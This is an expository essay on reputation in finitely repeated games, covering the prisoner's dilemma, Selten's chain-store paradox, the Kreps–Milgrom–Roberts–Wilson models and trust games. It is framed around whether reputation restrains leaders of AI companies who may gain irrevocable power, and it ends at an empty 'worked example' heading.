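# Reputation with a known end: how a few principled players sustain cooperation, and what this implies for leaders near a decisive AI moment

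## Why cooperation should collapse when the last round is known

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, a reputation is what others expect of someone because of how that person has behaved before. It has value as long as they can act on it by choosing whether to buy again, lend again or hand over more authority. This raises the question of whether the need for a good reputation restrains a leader who will one day hold power that no one can take back, both until that day and on the day itself. People now ask this about the heads of AI companies, whose systems may put them in that position, but the models that bear on it come from economics, and the central ones are more than forty years old. These models grew out of the result that if everyone is self-interested and knows which dealing will be the last, a good reputation should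 be worth nothing from the first day.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played three times

The result is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0. A lone defector gets some number above 1 and a lone cooperator some number below 0. With 1.5 and −1 for those two, the game looks like this, with Row's payoff first:

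| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other player defects. Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect, and each gets 0.

In a repeated game, the players play the same game several times and add up their payoffs. Economists call the game they repeat the stage game. Repetition seems to encourage cooperation, since a player who defects in one round can expect the other to retaliate in the next. There are too many possible strategies to check this by listing them all. A five-round prisoner's dilemma already gives each player more than two billion, as Rasmussen (2006) points out in *Reputation and Repeated Games*. The practical method is backward induction, which starts from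 the last round, where the players have no later rounds to consider, and works towards the first.

In a three-round game, let n be the number of rounds left, including the current one. Play starts at n = 3 and ends after n = 1.

With one round left (n = 1), no one can retaliate later, so the players face the plain prisoner's dilemma and both defect, whatever happened before. At n = 2, both players know they will defect in the last round whatever they do now, so only the current payoff matters and they defect again. At n = 3, they know they will both defect in the next two rounds, so the same reasoning applies. They defect three times and get 0 each, although cooperating three times would have given them 3 each.

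If both players cooperate for two rounds and defect only in the last, each gets 2. But a player who expects the other to follow that plan does better by defecting one round early, which earns 1, then 1.5, then 0, for a total of 2.5. If both see this and move their first defection to n = 2, each can expect a total of 1, and defecting at the very start gives 1.5, so the same reasoning moves the first defection back to the first round. Rasmussen shows that the players cannot escape this result even by making plans they would not want to carry out. In every Nash equilibrium of the game, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, both players defect in every round.

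Letting the players move in turn changes little. In the eighteenth century David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart, each of whom needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once the neighbour's crop is in, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this as a simple form of the trust game, in which one side decides whether to rely on someone who can then honour the trust or betray it. The trust game is closer to the position of a leader and the people who give the leader power. If they repeat it a known number of times, the leader will betray in the last round, so no one will rely on the leader then. The leader therefore has no future trust to protect in the round before.

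### Selten's chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten thought that something had gone wrong here, and Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, built a game to bring it out. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town one local rival may open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, each knowing everything that has happened so far. When a rival enters, the chain can accommodate it or start a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs in each town:

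| Rival's choice | Chain's response | Rival gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Enters | Fights | 0 | 0 |
| Stays out | None needed | 1 | 5 |

A price war in the twentieth town cannot deter later rivals, because there are none. The chain would therefore accommodate a rival there, earning 2 instead of 0, and the rival, foreseeing this, enters. Since the last rival will enter regardless, a price war in the nineteenth town has no deterrent value either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40.

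Few people would run a chain store this way. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986) gives an example in which the chain fights the first seven entrants and earns nothing from them. If that scares off only the next nine, the chain has already made 45, with four towns still to come. Selten expected well-informed players to depart from the theory, and called the gap between plausible play and theoretical reasoning a "disturbing disagreement". He warned against treating the story as a model of a real situation. He also found no mistake in the induction. He thought people could follow the argument and still not act on it because human reasoning has limits.

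The chain cannot deter rivals simply by announcing that it will fight. Once a rival has opened its shop, fighting is a pure loss, so *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) treats the threat as one that a rival should not believe. The threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, because if rivals believed it they would stay out and the chain would never have to fight. Selten had already introduced a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, which excludes such equilibria by requiring that a plan remain worth carrying out from any point the game might reach. Econlib dates the idea to 1965 and illustrates it with the chain store.

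According to Trockel, the deeper difficulty is that the rivals already know the chain's payoffs. They know it does not prefer fighting to sharing the market, so the eighth rival learns nothing from watching seven price wars. A chain store wants a reputation for ferocity and a leader may want one for good faith, but past conduct can build either only if it is evidence of something others don't already know, which it cannot be in Selten's game.

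### Games without a last round

If the game never ends, backward induction has no last round to start from, and threats can work. Suppose both players follow the Grim strategy, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value now of one unit of payoff in the next round. Lasting cooperation is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), while defecting now brings 1.5 and nothing afterwards, so neither player gains by defecting when δ is at least 1/3. Observers may say that such players are maintaining a reputation for cooperating. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, call this the interpretive approach and say that the word describes an equilibrium and "adds nothing to the formal analysis". After a hundred rounds of cooperation, the players face the same game they began with and have no more reason to trust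 each other than they did at the start. The theory does not even predict that they will cooperate, since defecting for ever is also an equilibrium, as are many patterns in between.

Cooperation can unravel even when nobody knows which round will be the last. Rasmussen distinguishes a game that has the same chance of stopping after every round from one that will stop at some unknown time before a fixed date. In the first, the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same, so Grim can still sustain cooperation if the chance of stopping is small. In the second, the longest possible future shrinks to nothing, and the unravelling returns. So even if a leader cannot say when irrevocable power will arrive, the induction can start from a date by which everyone knows it must have arrived.

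### What the argument takes for granted

Backward induction requires selfish players who also know a good deal about each other. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students arriving for a class who each know that the teacher will be late, but may each think that no one else knows. When one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

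In Hume's story, cooperation collapses if the farmer who must help first understands the stakes and knows that the other is rational. In a game of four alternating moves, the first player must know that the second knows that the first knows that the second is rational. Longer games require more layers of this knowledge, and it becomes harder to believe that real people have them all.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Rosenthal had challenged the assumption of rationality by asking acquaintances to choose between taking a sure sum and leaving the outcome to a stranger. The stranger could choose either nothing for both of them or one dollar for the stranger and a million for the acquaintance. A rational stranger would take the dollar, giving the acquaintance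 the million. Yet even when Rosenthal described the stranger as very sensible, people would settle for a sure sum of less than a million.

In a longer game such doubts compound. Rosenthal analysed a game in which players are more likely to choose the better option the more they gain from it. At the last move, the player has a 10 per cent chance of continuing, which backward induction rules out. One move earlier the chance is 22 per cent, because that player has less to lose by continuing, and it reaches 100 per cent before the calculation gets back to the first move.

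The players must also hold an odd belief halfway through the game. After a long run of mutual cooperation, each must still be sure that the other will defect at the next opportunity, though the other has never done so. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore recalls questioning in 1987 whether rational players would stick to their backward-induction strategies after a departure from the expected path. Robert Aumann has since formally defended the view that common knowledge of rationality at the outset still determines how play will go. That dispute is about what follows from common knowledge of rationality, but for a leader whom others know only from the outside, the more pressing doubt is whether those others have such knowledge at all.

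One can also change what counts as a solution. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player follows a rule such as Grim with the same probability at every point in the game, and so cannot drop it for the last round alone. Full cooperation then survives a known end if the number of rounds after the first, times the loss per round from mutual punishment, is at least twice the one-round gain from defecting. With the payoffs above, two rounds are enough. This may be a fair description of people who live by rules, but it leaves out those who make cooperation collapse by keeping the rule until the last round and then dropping it.

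### Doubt about who the other player is

In 1982, economists explained how cooperation could survive among selfish players with a known last round by dropping the assumption that players are certain whom they are dealing with. Their models follow John Harsanyi's treatment of games with incomplete information, in which a player may be one of several types and knows which, while the others have only probabilities. Two types matter for the question about leaders: a principled type, who keeps their word whatever the temptation, and an opportunist, who maximises their own payoff and keeps their word only when doing so serves that aim.

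The prior is the probability that others give, before play begins, to the player being principled. As they watch what the player does they revise it, and the current figure, p, is the player's reputation. Mailath and Samuelson call this the adverse selection approach. Here a reputation is a number that conduct can raise or lower. (The 1982 papers write δ for the prior, which can confuse readers used to δ as the discount factor.)

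People revise p by Bayes' rule. Suppose p = 0.1, and people think an opportunist would keep the promise this time with probability 0.5, while a principled leader would certainly keep it. The total probability of a kept promise is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Principled leaders account for 0.1 of that, so p rises to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, if the leader keeps the promise and falls to 0 if the leader breaks it. But if people think an opportunist would certainly have kept the promise too, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and p stays at 0.1, because conduct that both types would have shown is no evidence of principle.

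Players now act on their beliefs about each other and revise those beliefs as the game unfolds, so a solution has to specify both strategies and beliefs. Kreps and Wilson use sequential equilibrium. Whenever players have to choose, they hold a belief about what has happened so far, including which type they face. These beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Each player's choice must be the best available from that point on, given those beliefs and what the others will do later. This applies even at points no one expects to reach, which rules out empty threats like the chain store's.

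Bayes' rule does not apply when the leader breaks faith in a round where everyone was certain that even an opportunist would keep it. The rule would require dividing by zero, so the theorist has to choose what the others then believe. In the equivalent case in the chain-store game, Kreps and Wilson assume that the rivals treat a single failure to fight as lasting proof of weakness. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, though some other choices would not give an equilibrium.

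Doubt about a player's type changes the step at n = 2. The induction worked because nothing a player did in that round could affect the next. Kreps and Wilson saw the same gap in Selten's game, which lacked "a plausible mechanism that connects behavior in otherwise independent markets". Doubt provides that mechanism because a defection now reveals an opportunist, and the other player will treat them as one from then on, which lowers their payoff in later rounds. Kreps and colleagues proved that even a small chance of facing a player who returns cooperation for cooperation limits the number of rounds with defection, however long the game. At n = 1 there are no later rounds, so an opportunist has no further use for a good reputation. Against a partner who still cooperates, the opportunist again earns 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating.

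## A small chance of a tit-for-tat player: the 1982 prisoner's dilemma result

In the main model of their 1982 paper, Kreps and colleagues keep the prisoner's dilemma and the known last round, but make one player unsure about the other. Column is an opportunist, and both players know it. Row is very probably an opportunist too, but Column thinks there is a probability p that Row can only play tit-for-tat.

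Tit-for-tat means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. A player bound to this rule is a committed type because they follow it even in the last round, when defecting would give them a higher payoff. They are also conditionally principled, since they never defect first and they answer a defection with a defection. They cooperate again one round after the other player does, whereas a player using the Grim strategy would keep defecting for the rest of the game.

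Here is the stage game in general form, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | b, a |
| **Row defects** | a, b | 0, 0 |

As before, a is above 1 and b is below 0. The model also requires a + b < 2, since otherwise the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. They play N rounds and add up their payoffs without discounting (δ = 1). The examples below use a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, so a player who cooperates alone loses half as much as in the three-round game.

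Kreps and colleagues assume that a tit-for-tat Row has no other strategy available. They could instead have given this Row unusual payoffs that make tit-for-tat the best choice whatever happens, which they say would better fit the everyday idea of a reputation. This alternative would also lengthen the proof, which relies on a single departure from tit-for-tat revealing that Row is an opportunist.

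### Why an opportunist imitates tit-for-tat

If Row departs from tit-for-tat even once, both players know that Row is an opportunist. Backward induction then applies again and each player gets 0 from the remaining rounds, so Row gives up any gains that further cooperation might have brought.

For this reason, Row always answers a defection with a defection. A tit-for-tat Row does so by definition, and an opportunistic Row who cooperated instead would lose payoff in that round and reveal their type.

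Suppose Column has just cooperated and n rounds remain. Column could cooperate until Row defects, then defect in every later round. Against a tit-for-tat Row, this plan earns 1 in every round, or n in all. Against an opportunist, the worst case is that Row defects at once, which gives Column b in that round and 0 afterwards. The plan is therefore worth at least pn + b. With p = 0.1 and 60 rounds left, that is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Column's expected payoff in equilibrium must be at least this high, because this plan is always available.

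If Column defected in the previous round, Row will certainly defect in this one, and Column must cooperate at a loss for one round to get a tit-for-tat Row to cooperate again. Column then gets b for the current round and at least p(n − 1) + b for the rest, for a total of at least p(n − 1) + 2b.

This gives Row a guarantee too, because Row can copy Column and never fall far behind. When Column defects against a cooperating Row, Column gets a and Row gets b. Row then defects until Column cooperates again, and in that round Row gets a and Column gets b. At most one such loss can be left unrecovered at the end, so Row finishes no more than a − b behind. Kreps and colleagues add, by an induction they do not write out, that Column does at least as well against an imitator as against an opportunist's actual equilibrium strategy, so Column's guarantees still hold when Row imitates. Row therefore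 gets at least the lower of those guarantees minus a − b, which is p(n − 1) + 3b − a.

Row can now compare the two courses. Say that Column has just cooperated and n rounds remain. By defecting, Row gets at most a in this round and nothing later. By cooperating, Row gets at worst b in this round, followed by the imitator's guarantee with n − 1 rounds left, which is p(n − 2) + 3b − a. Cooperating is certainly better when

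n > (2a − 4b + 2p)/p.

With p = 0.1 and 60 rounds left, defecting earns Row at most 1.5, while cooperating earns at least −0.5 + 5.8 − 3 = 2.3. The two bounds are equal when 52 rounds remain, so while more than 52 remain, an opportunist is certain to play as a tit-for-tat player would. With p = 0.01, the threshold is 502 rounds.

Since both types of Row behave identically, this cooperation doesn't change p. After a thousand rounds of it, Column can still be 99 per cent sure that Row is an opportunist. In this model, people would likewise learn nothing from a clean record that a leader built while everyone could see that the end was far off.

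Solving the condition for p shows how much doubt a game of a given length needs. With these payoffs, p must exceed 5/(n − 2). In a game of 1,000 rounds, a probability just above 0.005 is enough to make an opportunist start by imitating. With 20 rounds left, p must exceed 0.28, which is no longer a small chance. Below that level, the proof leaves open what Row does, so it does not show that cooperation fails.

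### How much defection can remain

Row's imitation does not settle what Column will do. Row will retaliate against an early defection, but Column may still choose to defect.

Suppose a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, and Column defects once and then returns to cooperating. Column gets 1.5 and then −0.5, a total of 1 over two rounds, compared with 2 from steady cooperation. If Column defects three times in a row before returning to cooperation, the payoffs are 1.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which also total 1, compared with 4 from steady cooperation. Column therefore loses 1 for each early defection.

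Column would accept such a loss only if steady cooperation led to a worse endgame. That can happen, because a game may have several equilibria that differ in how the players act near the end. But with p = 0.1, Row is certain to imitate until 52 rounds remain, so only the last 52 rounds can make up for Column's earlier losses. Those rounds can offset only a limited number of defections, and that limit does not grow with the length of the game.

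Column can secure at least N − 52.5 by cooperating until Row defects. If Column defects k times before the last 52 rounds, it can get at most about N − k, so k cannot be much above 52. The paper's formula gives a slightly looser upper bound on early defections, (2a − 5b + 2p)/(p × min{2 − a − b, 1}), which is 57 here. The min term is the least that Column can lose from an early defection, which is 1 with these payoffs and less when a + b is above 1.

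Each of those 57 defections provokes one from Row in the following round, so they can spoil at most 114 rounds. Adding the last 52, in which anything may happen, gives a limit of 166 rounds with any defection at all, whether the game lasts 200 rounds or 200,000. Kreps and colleagues do not work out these cases themselves. Their formulas give the following for a = 1.5 and b = −0.5:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
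|---|---|---|
| Every sequential equilibrium: an opportunist Row imitates for certain while more than … rounds remain | 52 | 502 |
| Every sequential equilibrium: most rounds in which anyone defects | 166 | 1,606 |
| Undominated equilibria only: no one defects while more than … rounds remain | 53 | 503 |

The last row also requires the equilibrium to be undominated, meaning that no other sequential equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Kreps and colleagues point out that if someone defects early in an equilibrium, the players could instead skip that defection and continue as they would have after it. This would also be an equilibrium, and a better one for both players. Undominated equilibria therefore contain no early defections.

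People usually mean this version when they summarise the result as cooperation until the last few rounds. It assumes that the players coordinate on an efficient equilibrium, which selfishness and Bayes' rule do not ensure. With that assumption, the first 497 rounds of a 1,000-round game with p = 0.01 pass without a defection. Without it, defections could in principle occur throughout, since the limit of 1,606 rounds with a defection exceeds the length of the game. An opportunist Row would still imitate tit-for-tat for the first 498 rounds, but Column might provoke some retaliation along the way. The assumption matters less in a game of 10,000 rounds, because at least 8,394 of them must be free of defection in any sequential equilibrium.

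### Why they cooperate when both expect a defection

Column knows that Row is probably an opportunist who will defect sooner or later. Column also plans to defect by the final round, when even a tit-for-tat Row can no longer retaliate. Despite these plans, the two can cooperate for hundreds of rounds.

Cooperating until Row defects is a good gamble for Column. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, p = 0.01, and Column assumes the worst, that an opportunist Row would defect from the first round. Cooperating until Row defects then gives Column a 1 per cent chance of earning 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 0.5, for an expected payoff of about 9.5. If Column always defects, the only gain is 1.5 in the first round against a tit-for-tat Row, for an expected payoff of 0.015. In a longer game, the gamble would be worth taking at an even smaller p.

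Once Row sees that Column will start by cooperating, an opportunistic Row no longer has a reason to defect from the first round. Defecting would earn 1.5 once and end the cooperation, while imitating tit-for-tat earns 1 a round for as long as Column goes along with it. Column's pessimistic belief was therefore mistaken, and cooperating is even more attractive because Column gains from both types of Row, at least until late in the game.

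Neither player has to deceive the other for this to work. Column can be nearly certain that Row is pretending and still have no reason to call the bluff, because Column also earns 1 a round while the pretence lasts. When Row defects, Column loses 0.5 in that round and the prospect of further cooperation, but keeps everything earned before. Each player wants to be the first to defect, but wants that defection to come late.

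People who rely on a leader may be in Column's position. Even if they think the leader is probably an opportunist, they may do well to rely on that leader while the end is far away. Their reliance does not show that they expect the leader to be trustworthy in the last round.

### What the other player might be committed to

The result depends on which fixed rule Column thinks Row may be following. A small chance that Row always cooperates, whatever Column does, would not sustain cooperation. Column could defect in every round and such a Row would still cooperate, so an opportunist would have no reason to imitate a player whom Column was going to exploit. Tit-for-tat works because a player who follows it makes their cooperation conditional on Column's.

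In *Lecture 9*, a set of teaching notes on reputation, Wolitzky (2024) calls this dependence an apparent limitation of the 1982 results. Similarly, in the chain-store game, a small chance that the chain always fights can deter entry, but a small chance that it always accommodates changes nothing.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) assumes that each player has a small probability of being "crazy". A crazy player follows a particular pattern of play as long as everyone always has, and after any departure switches permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the pattern is mutual cooperation, this is the Grim strategy.

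For the proof, suppose no one has defected yet and n rounds remain. A selfish player who defects now gets at most a, and then 0 in every later round. A selfish player who keeps cooperating gets n if the other player is crazy. If the other player is not crazy, the cooperator gets at worst b, since they can defect in every round after the other player first defects. Each player is crazy with probability p, so cooperating is better if pn + (1 − p)b > a. For a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, this holds when at least 20 rounds remain if p = 0.1, and when at least 200 remain if p = 0.01.

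Those numbers are much smaller than 52 and 502, but the conclusion is weaker. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a cooperative equilibrium exists for a kind of commitment they chose to produce it, whereas Kreps and colleagues prove what must happen in every sequential equilibrium, with doubt about only one player.

The same method also supports less attractive outcomes. Suppose both players cooperate for three rounds, and in every fourth round Row defects while Column cooperates. With the payoffs above, Row averages 1.125 a round and Column 0.625. Both do better than they would under constant defection, so Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem applies. In a long enough game, selfish players can keep this pattern going until near the end if there is a small chance that each of them is committed to it. So if people believe a leader may have principles, we can predict little from that until we know what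 they think those principles are. Kreps and colleagues also tried other kinds of doubt, including doubt about whether the players enjoy mutual cooperation and about what each knows of the other's knowledge.

The 1982 paper calls tit-for-tat a "strikingly simple and quite natural strategy" and mentions that it had won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament, in which entrants submitted strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That makes it believable that some people play this way, but it is weaker support for the idea that they would survive in a game with a known end. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to limits on the strategies allowed, which had changed the game's equilibria. In new simulations that kept the finite game's equilibria, opportunists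 eventually exploited the cooperators out of existence, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

Within a single game it makes no difference whether any tit-for-tat players exist, because the proof uses only Column's belief. Over many games it does matter, because each game that reaches its end gives people another chance to see what their opponents do there. Conlon (2003), in *Hope springs eternal*, finds that if there are no cooperative types, players eventually learn this and cooperation breaks down. So a belief in principled players can last only if some exist, or if too few games have been completed for anyone to find out that none do. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* presents an evolutionary model that includes rational players and in which uncertainty about types arises from the model itself instead of being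 assumed.

### The endgame the proof leaves open

Kreps and colleagues warn that their bounds are loose, and give an example with p = 1, a = 1.5 and b = −1. Column is then certain of facing tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but the bound for undominated equilibria is 10 rounds.

The bounds are loose because they combine worst-case assumptions. Column's guarantee assigns no value to the rounds in which an opportunist cooperates, although the proof later shows that an opportunist will cooperate for most of a long game. Row's guarantee also assumes that Column has just defected and will finish one exploitation ahead. The figures of 52 and 502 are therefore upper limits on how early an opportunist might stop being certain to imitate, and poor estimates of when that would happen.

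Replacing them with estimates would require solving the last rounds. Kreps and colleagues decline to do this for their game because play near the end is very complex. The last three rounds, again with a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, illustrate this complexity.

At n = 1, Column defects whatever has happened before. Row therefore gains nothing from a good reputation, so an opportunist Row already defects at n = 2. Column may still want to cooperate at n = 2, because a tit-for-tat Row would respond by cooperating at n = 1, where Column could defect and earn 1.5. Cooperating is worth the risk only if p is above 1/3.

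Suppose p started at 0.1 and an opportunist would imitate for certain up to and including n = 3. Column would reach n = 2 with p still at 0.1 and would defect, so an opportunist would gain nothing from cooperating at n = 3 and would defect there instead. Now suppose an opportunist would defect for certain at n = 3. If Row cooperated in that round, Column would be certain that Row was a tit-for-tat player and would cooperate at n = 2, so an opportunist could profit by cooperating at n = 3 after all. Since neither plan can be an equilibrium, an opportunist who gets this far with a low reputation must defect with some probability between 0 and 1, and Column has to work out how much to raise p each time Row cooperates in such a round.

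The problem becomes manageable if the players move in turn. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) solved such a version and tested it in the laboratory in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. One player moves first in each of ten rounds, and the other sees that move before responding. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7 points, and mutual defection gives each 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator 0. The first mover thinks the second may be a tit-for-tat player.

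This game has only one sequential equilibrium. If the first mover initially thinks it likely enough that the second mover is a tit-for-tat player for any trust to be possible, an opportunistic second mover begins by imitating tit-for-tat perfectly. Unless that initial probability is above 4/7, the opportunist later starts to defect at random, so each further act of cooperation raises the first mover's estimate. The probability needed for trust rises as the end approaches and reaches 4/7 in the tenth round. In that round, the first mover gets 4 points for certain by defecting, while cooperating yields 7 against a tit-for-tat player and 0 against an opportunist.

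This solution gives a way to judge how loose the 1982 bounds are. In Cox and colleagues' game, each extra round left multiplies the belief needed for trust by 4/7. With p = 0.1, an opportunist may therefore begin to defect only in the last five rounds, and with p = 0.01, given a long enough game, only in the last nine. When their payoffs are rescaled to the form Kreps and colleagues use, with mutual defection worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, the 1982 formula for certain imitation gives bounds of about 109 and 1,069 rounds. The comparison is imperfect because the order of moves differs, but it suggests that an opportunist may keep cooperating until much closer to the end than the 1982 bounds guarantee, and that making p ten times smaller may make the first defection only a few rounds earlier.

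## How an opportunist behaves as the end approaches

Kreps and colleagues left the last rounds of their prisoner's dilemma unsolved. The chain-store game is easier to solve because the players move in turn. Kreps and Wilson worked out what each side does for any level of reputation and any number of rounds left.

### The chain store, solved to the last rival

A rival gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the chain accommodates it, and b − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, where b is between 0 and 1. The chain gets a, which is above 1, if the rival stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −1 if it fights. On this scale, Selten's payoffs have b = 1/2 and a = 1.5. Kreps and Wilson then add a probability p that the chain is "strong", meaning it gains from fighting and always fights. This probability represents the chain's reputation for ferocity. A "weak" chain has the payoffs above.

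With one round left, a weak chain accommodates. A rival that enters can therefore expect b − p on average, and it stays out if p is above b. With n rounds left, the equilibrium is as follows:

- The rival stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it. At exactly bⁿ it is indifferent, and stays out with probability 1/a.
- If a rival enters, a weak chain fights for certain when p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. When p is lower, the chain fights with just enough probability that a fight raises p to exactly bⁿ⁻¹.
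- If the chain ever accommodates a rival, p drops to 0 for good and every later rival enters.

Kreps and Wilson trace the game for p = 0.1 and b = 1/2. While five or more rounds remain, even a weak chain would fight, so no rival enters. With four left, a weak chain might give way, but the overall chance of a fight is still 0.8, so the rival stays out. With three left, p is below the 0.125 needed to deter entry, so the rival enters. A weak chain now fights with probability 1/3. If it gives way, the last two rivals enter unopposed. If it fights, p rises to 0.25, which leaves the next rival indifferent between entering and staying out.

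In Selten's game of 20 towns, these rules keep out the first 17 rivals. The chain's reputation stays at 0.1 through those rounds because, without entry, rivals learn nothing about how it would have responded. A weak chain can expect to earn 91 in Selten's original units, compared with 40 when everyone knows it is weak.

Kreps and Wilson point out that even a one-in-a-thousand prior that the chain is strong deters entry whenever more than ten rounds remain. With b = 1/2, b¹⁰ is 1/1,024, just under one in a thousand, so even a weak chain would fight with eleven or more rounds left.

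The game has other sequential equilibria, but they rest on strange beliefs. In one, with two rounds left and p = 2/3, both types of chain accommodate the first rival because the second rival would treat a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that fighting never lower a chain's reputation for being strong. Equilibrium play is then unique, except at certain exact values of p.

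The thresholds follow a simple rule that also holds in more general versions of the game. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, find that a rival's threshold is always the one-round threshold multiplied by the chain's own threshold for certain fighting, just as bⁿ is b times bⁿ⁻¹. Both thresholds still rise as the deadline approaches in their model, even though outside news about the chain's type arrives every round and can prevent full deterrence.

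### What Milgrom and Roberts added

Many economists thought a firm would be foolish to ruin a rival by cutting prices, since the price war costs more than it brings in and new rivals can appear afterwards. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, a companion paper to Kreps and Wilson's, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) argued that the price war may pay for itself by scaring off rivals in other markets. They cite early twentieth-century government inquiries in Britain and the United States that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, though they admit the motive is hard to establish.

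In this model, rivals also do not know how much a fight costs the chain. In each round, a chain fights only if its cost is below a critical level. That level falls towards the end, when fewer markets remain to protect, so high-cost chains give way earlier than low-cost ones. No chain has to randomise, but rivals still cannot predict when a particular chain will give way, because they do not know its cost.

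Milgrom and Roberts also calculate how many rivals would ever challenge a chain that always fights. Suppose each rival could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would from unopposed entry. If rivals initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is an automatic fighter, at most 4 will enter, however many markets there are. At one in a million the limit is 9, and at one in a billion it is 14. The limits are low because rivals enter only when they think a fight fairly unlikely, so each fight raises the chain's reputation by a large factor.

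They find that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often, because more rounds remain or the discount factor δ is higher. They expect this to hold well beyond price wars, and suggest that people who move often may have less reason to build a reputation for honest dealing.

In another example, a chain can deter a rival even when both of its rivals know that it is ordinary, because the chain is unsure what the second rival knows. It faces the two rivals in turn. It knows that the first is informed, but thinks there is an even chance that the second is not. The chain loses 0.2 by fighting the first. If the second is uninformed, a fight makes it think the chain is as likely as not to be a predator, so it takes a safe 0.8 elsewhere and the chain earns 1. The chain therefore expects to gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting, compared with 0 from giving way. The first rival can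 work this out, so it stays away.

### The same solution for a trust game

In the trust game, the player builds a reputation for keeping faith rather than for ferocity. Raub and Buskens (2008), in *Theory and Empirical Research in Analytical Sociology*, call it a one-sided prisoner's dilemma because only one player can gain by acting opportunistically. They distinguish it from the problem of confidence, which is doubt about whether someone can do what they promised.

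Measure everything from what each side gets if the truster refuses, and let the stakes be the same in every round:

| Truster | Leader | Truster gets | Opportunist gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No choice | 0 | 0 |
| Trusts | Honours | 1 | 1 |
| Trusts | Betrays | −L | g |

Because g is above 1, betraying trust yields more than honouring it in any single round. A principled leader always honours trust. A small prior probability that a leader is principled is a standard assumption in this literature. *Investments in and returns on network embeddedness*, by Frey, Buskens and Corten, uses priors of 5, 20 and 40 per cent.

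If h is the overall chance that the leader will honour, trusting is worth h − (1 − h)L on average. This is at least 0 when h is at least the trust threshold, t = L/(1 + L). The threshold is 0.5 for someone who stands to lose as much as they could gain, and 0.95 for someone who stands to lose 19 times as much as they could gain.

With one round left, an opportunist betrays, so the chance of honour is p and the truster relies on the leader only if p ≥ t. With two rounds left and p below t, an opportunist who honours will be trusted in the last round only if honouring raises p to t. By Bayes' rule, an honoured round raises p to p/h, where h is the chance of honour in that round. This equals t when h = p/t. The truster will rely on the leader in that round only if h ≥ t, so p must be at least t².

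The same step works for every earlier round. With n rounds left, the results are:

- Trusters rely on the leader if p is above tⁿ and refuse if it is below.
- An opportunist honours for certain if p is at least tⁿ⁻¹. Below that, the opportunist honours just often enough for an honoured round to raise p to exactly tⁿ⁻¹.

This is the chain-store solution with t in place of b. It also gives the rule in Cox and colleagues' alternating prisoner's dilemma, where each extra round multiplied the belief needed for trust by 4/7.

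Once p has risen to exactly the level needed, the next truster is indifferent and trusts with some probability r. This r must also make an opportunist indifferent between betraying and honouring one round earlier. Betraying in that round earns g and nothing later. Honouring earns 1, plus a probability r of earning g by betraying in the next round. The two are equal when r = (g − 1)/g.

The games differ in what happens when the other side stays away. A chain store wants rivals to stay out, and if one enters later, the chain can still fight and rebuild its reputation. A leader who is refused gets nothing and has no chance to prove trustworthy. The refusal leaves p unchanged while the level needed for trust rises, so one refusal in the endgame leads to refusal in every later round, for principled leaders as well as opportunists.

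Kreps and Wilson find that discounting leaves their thresholds unchanged as long as the chain is patient enough, though the rivals randomise differently. In the trust game, the thresholds hold when δ is at least (g − 1)/g, which is 0.5 if betrayal yields twice as much as honouring. A less patient opportunist betrays at the first opportunity.

### A worked example

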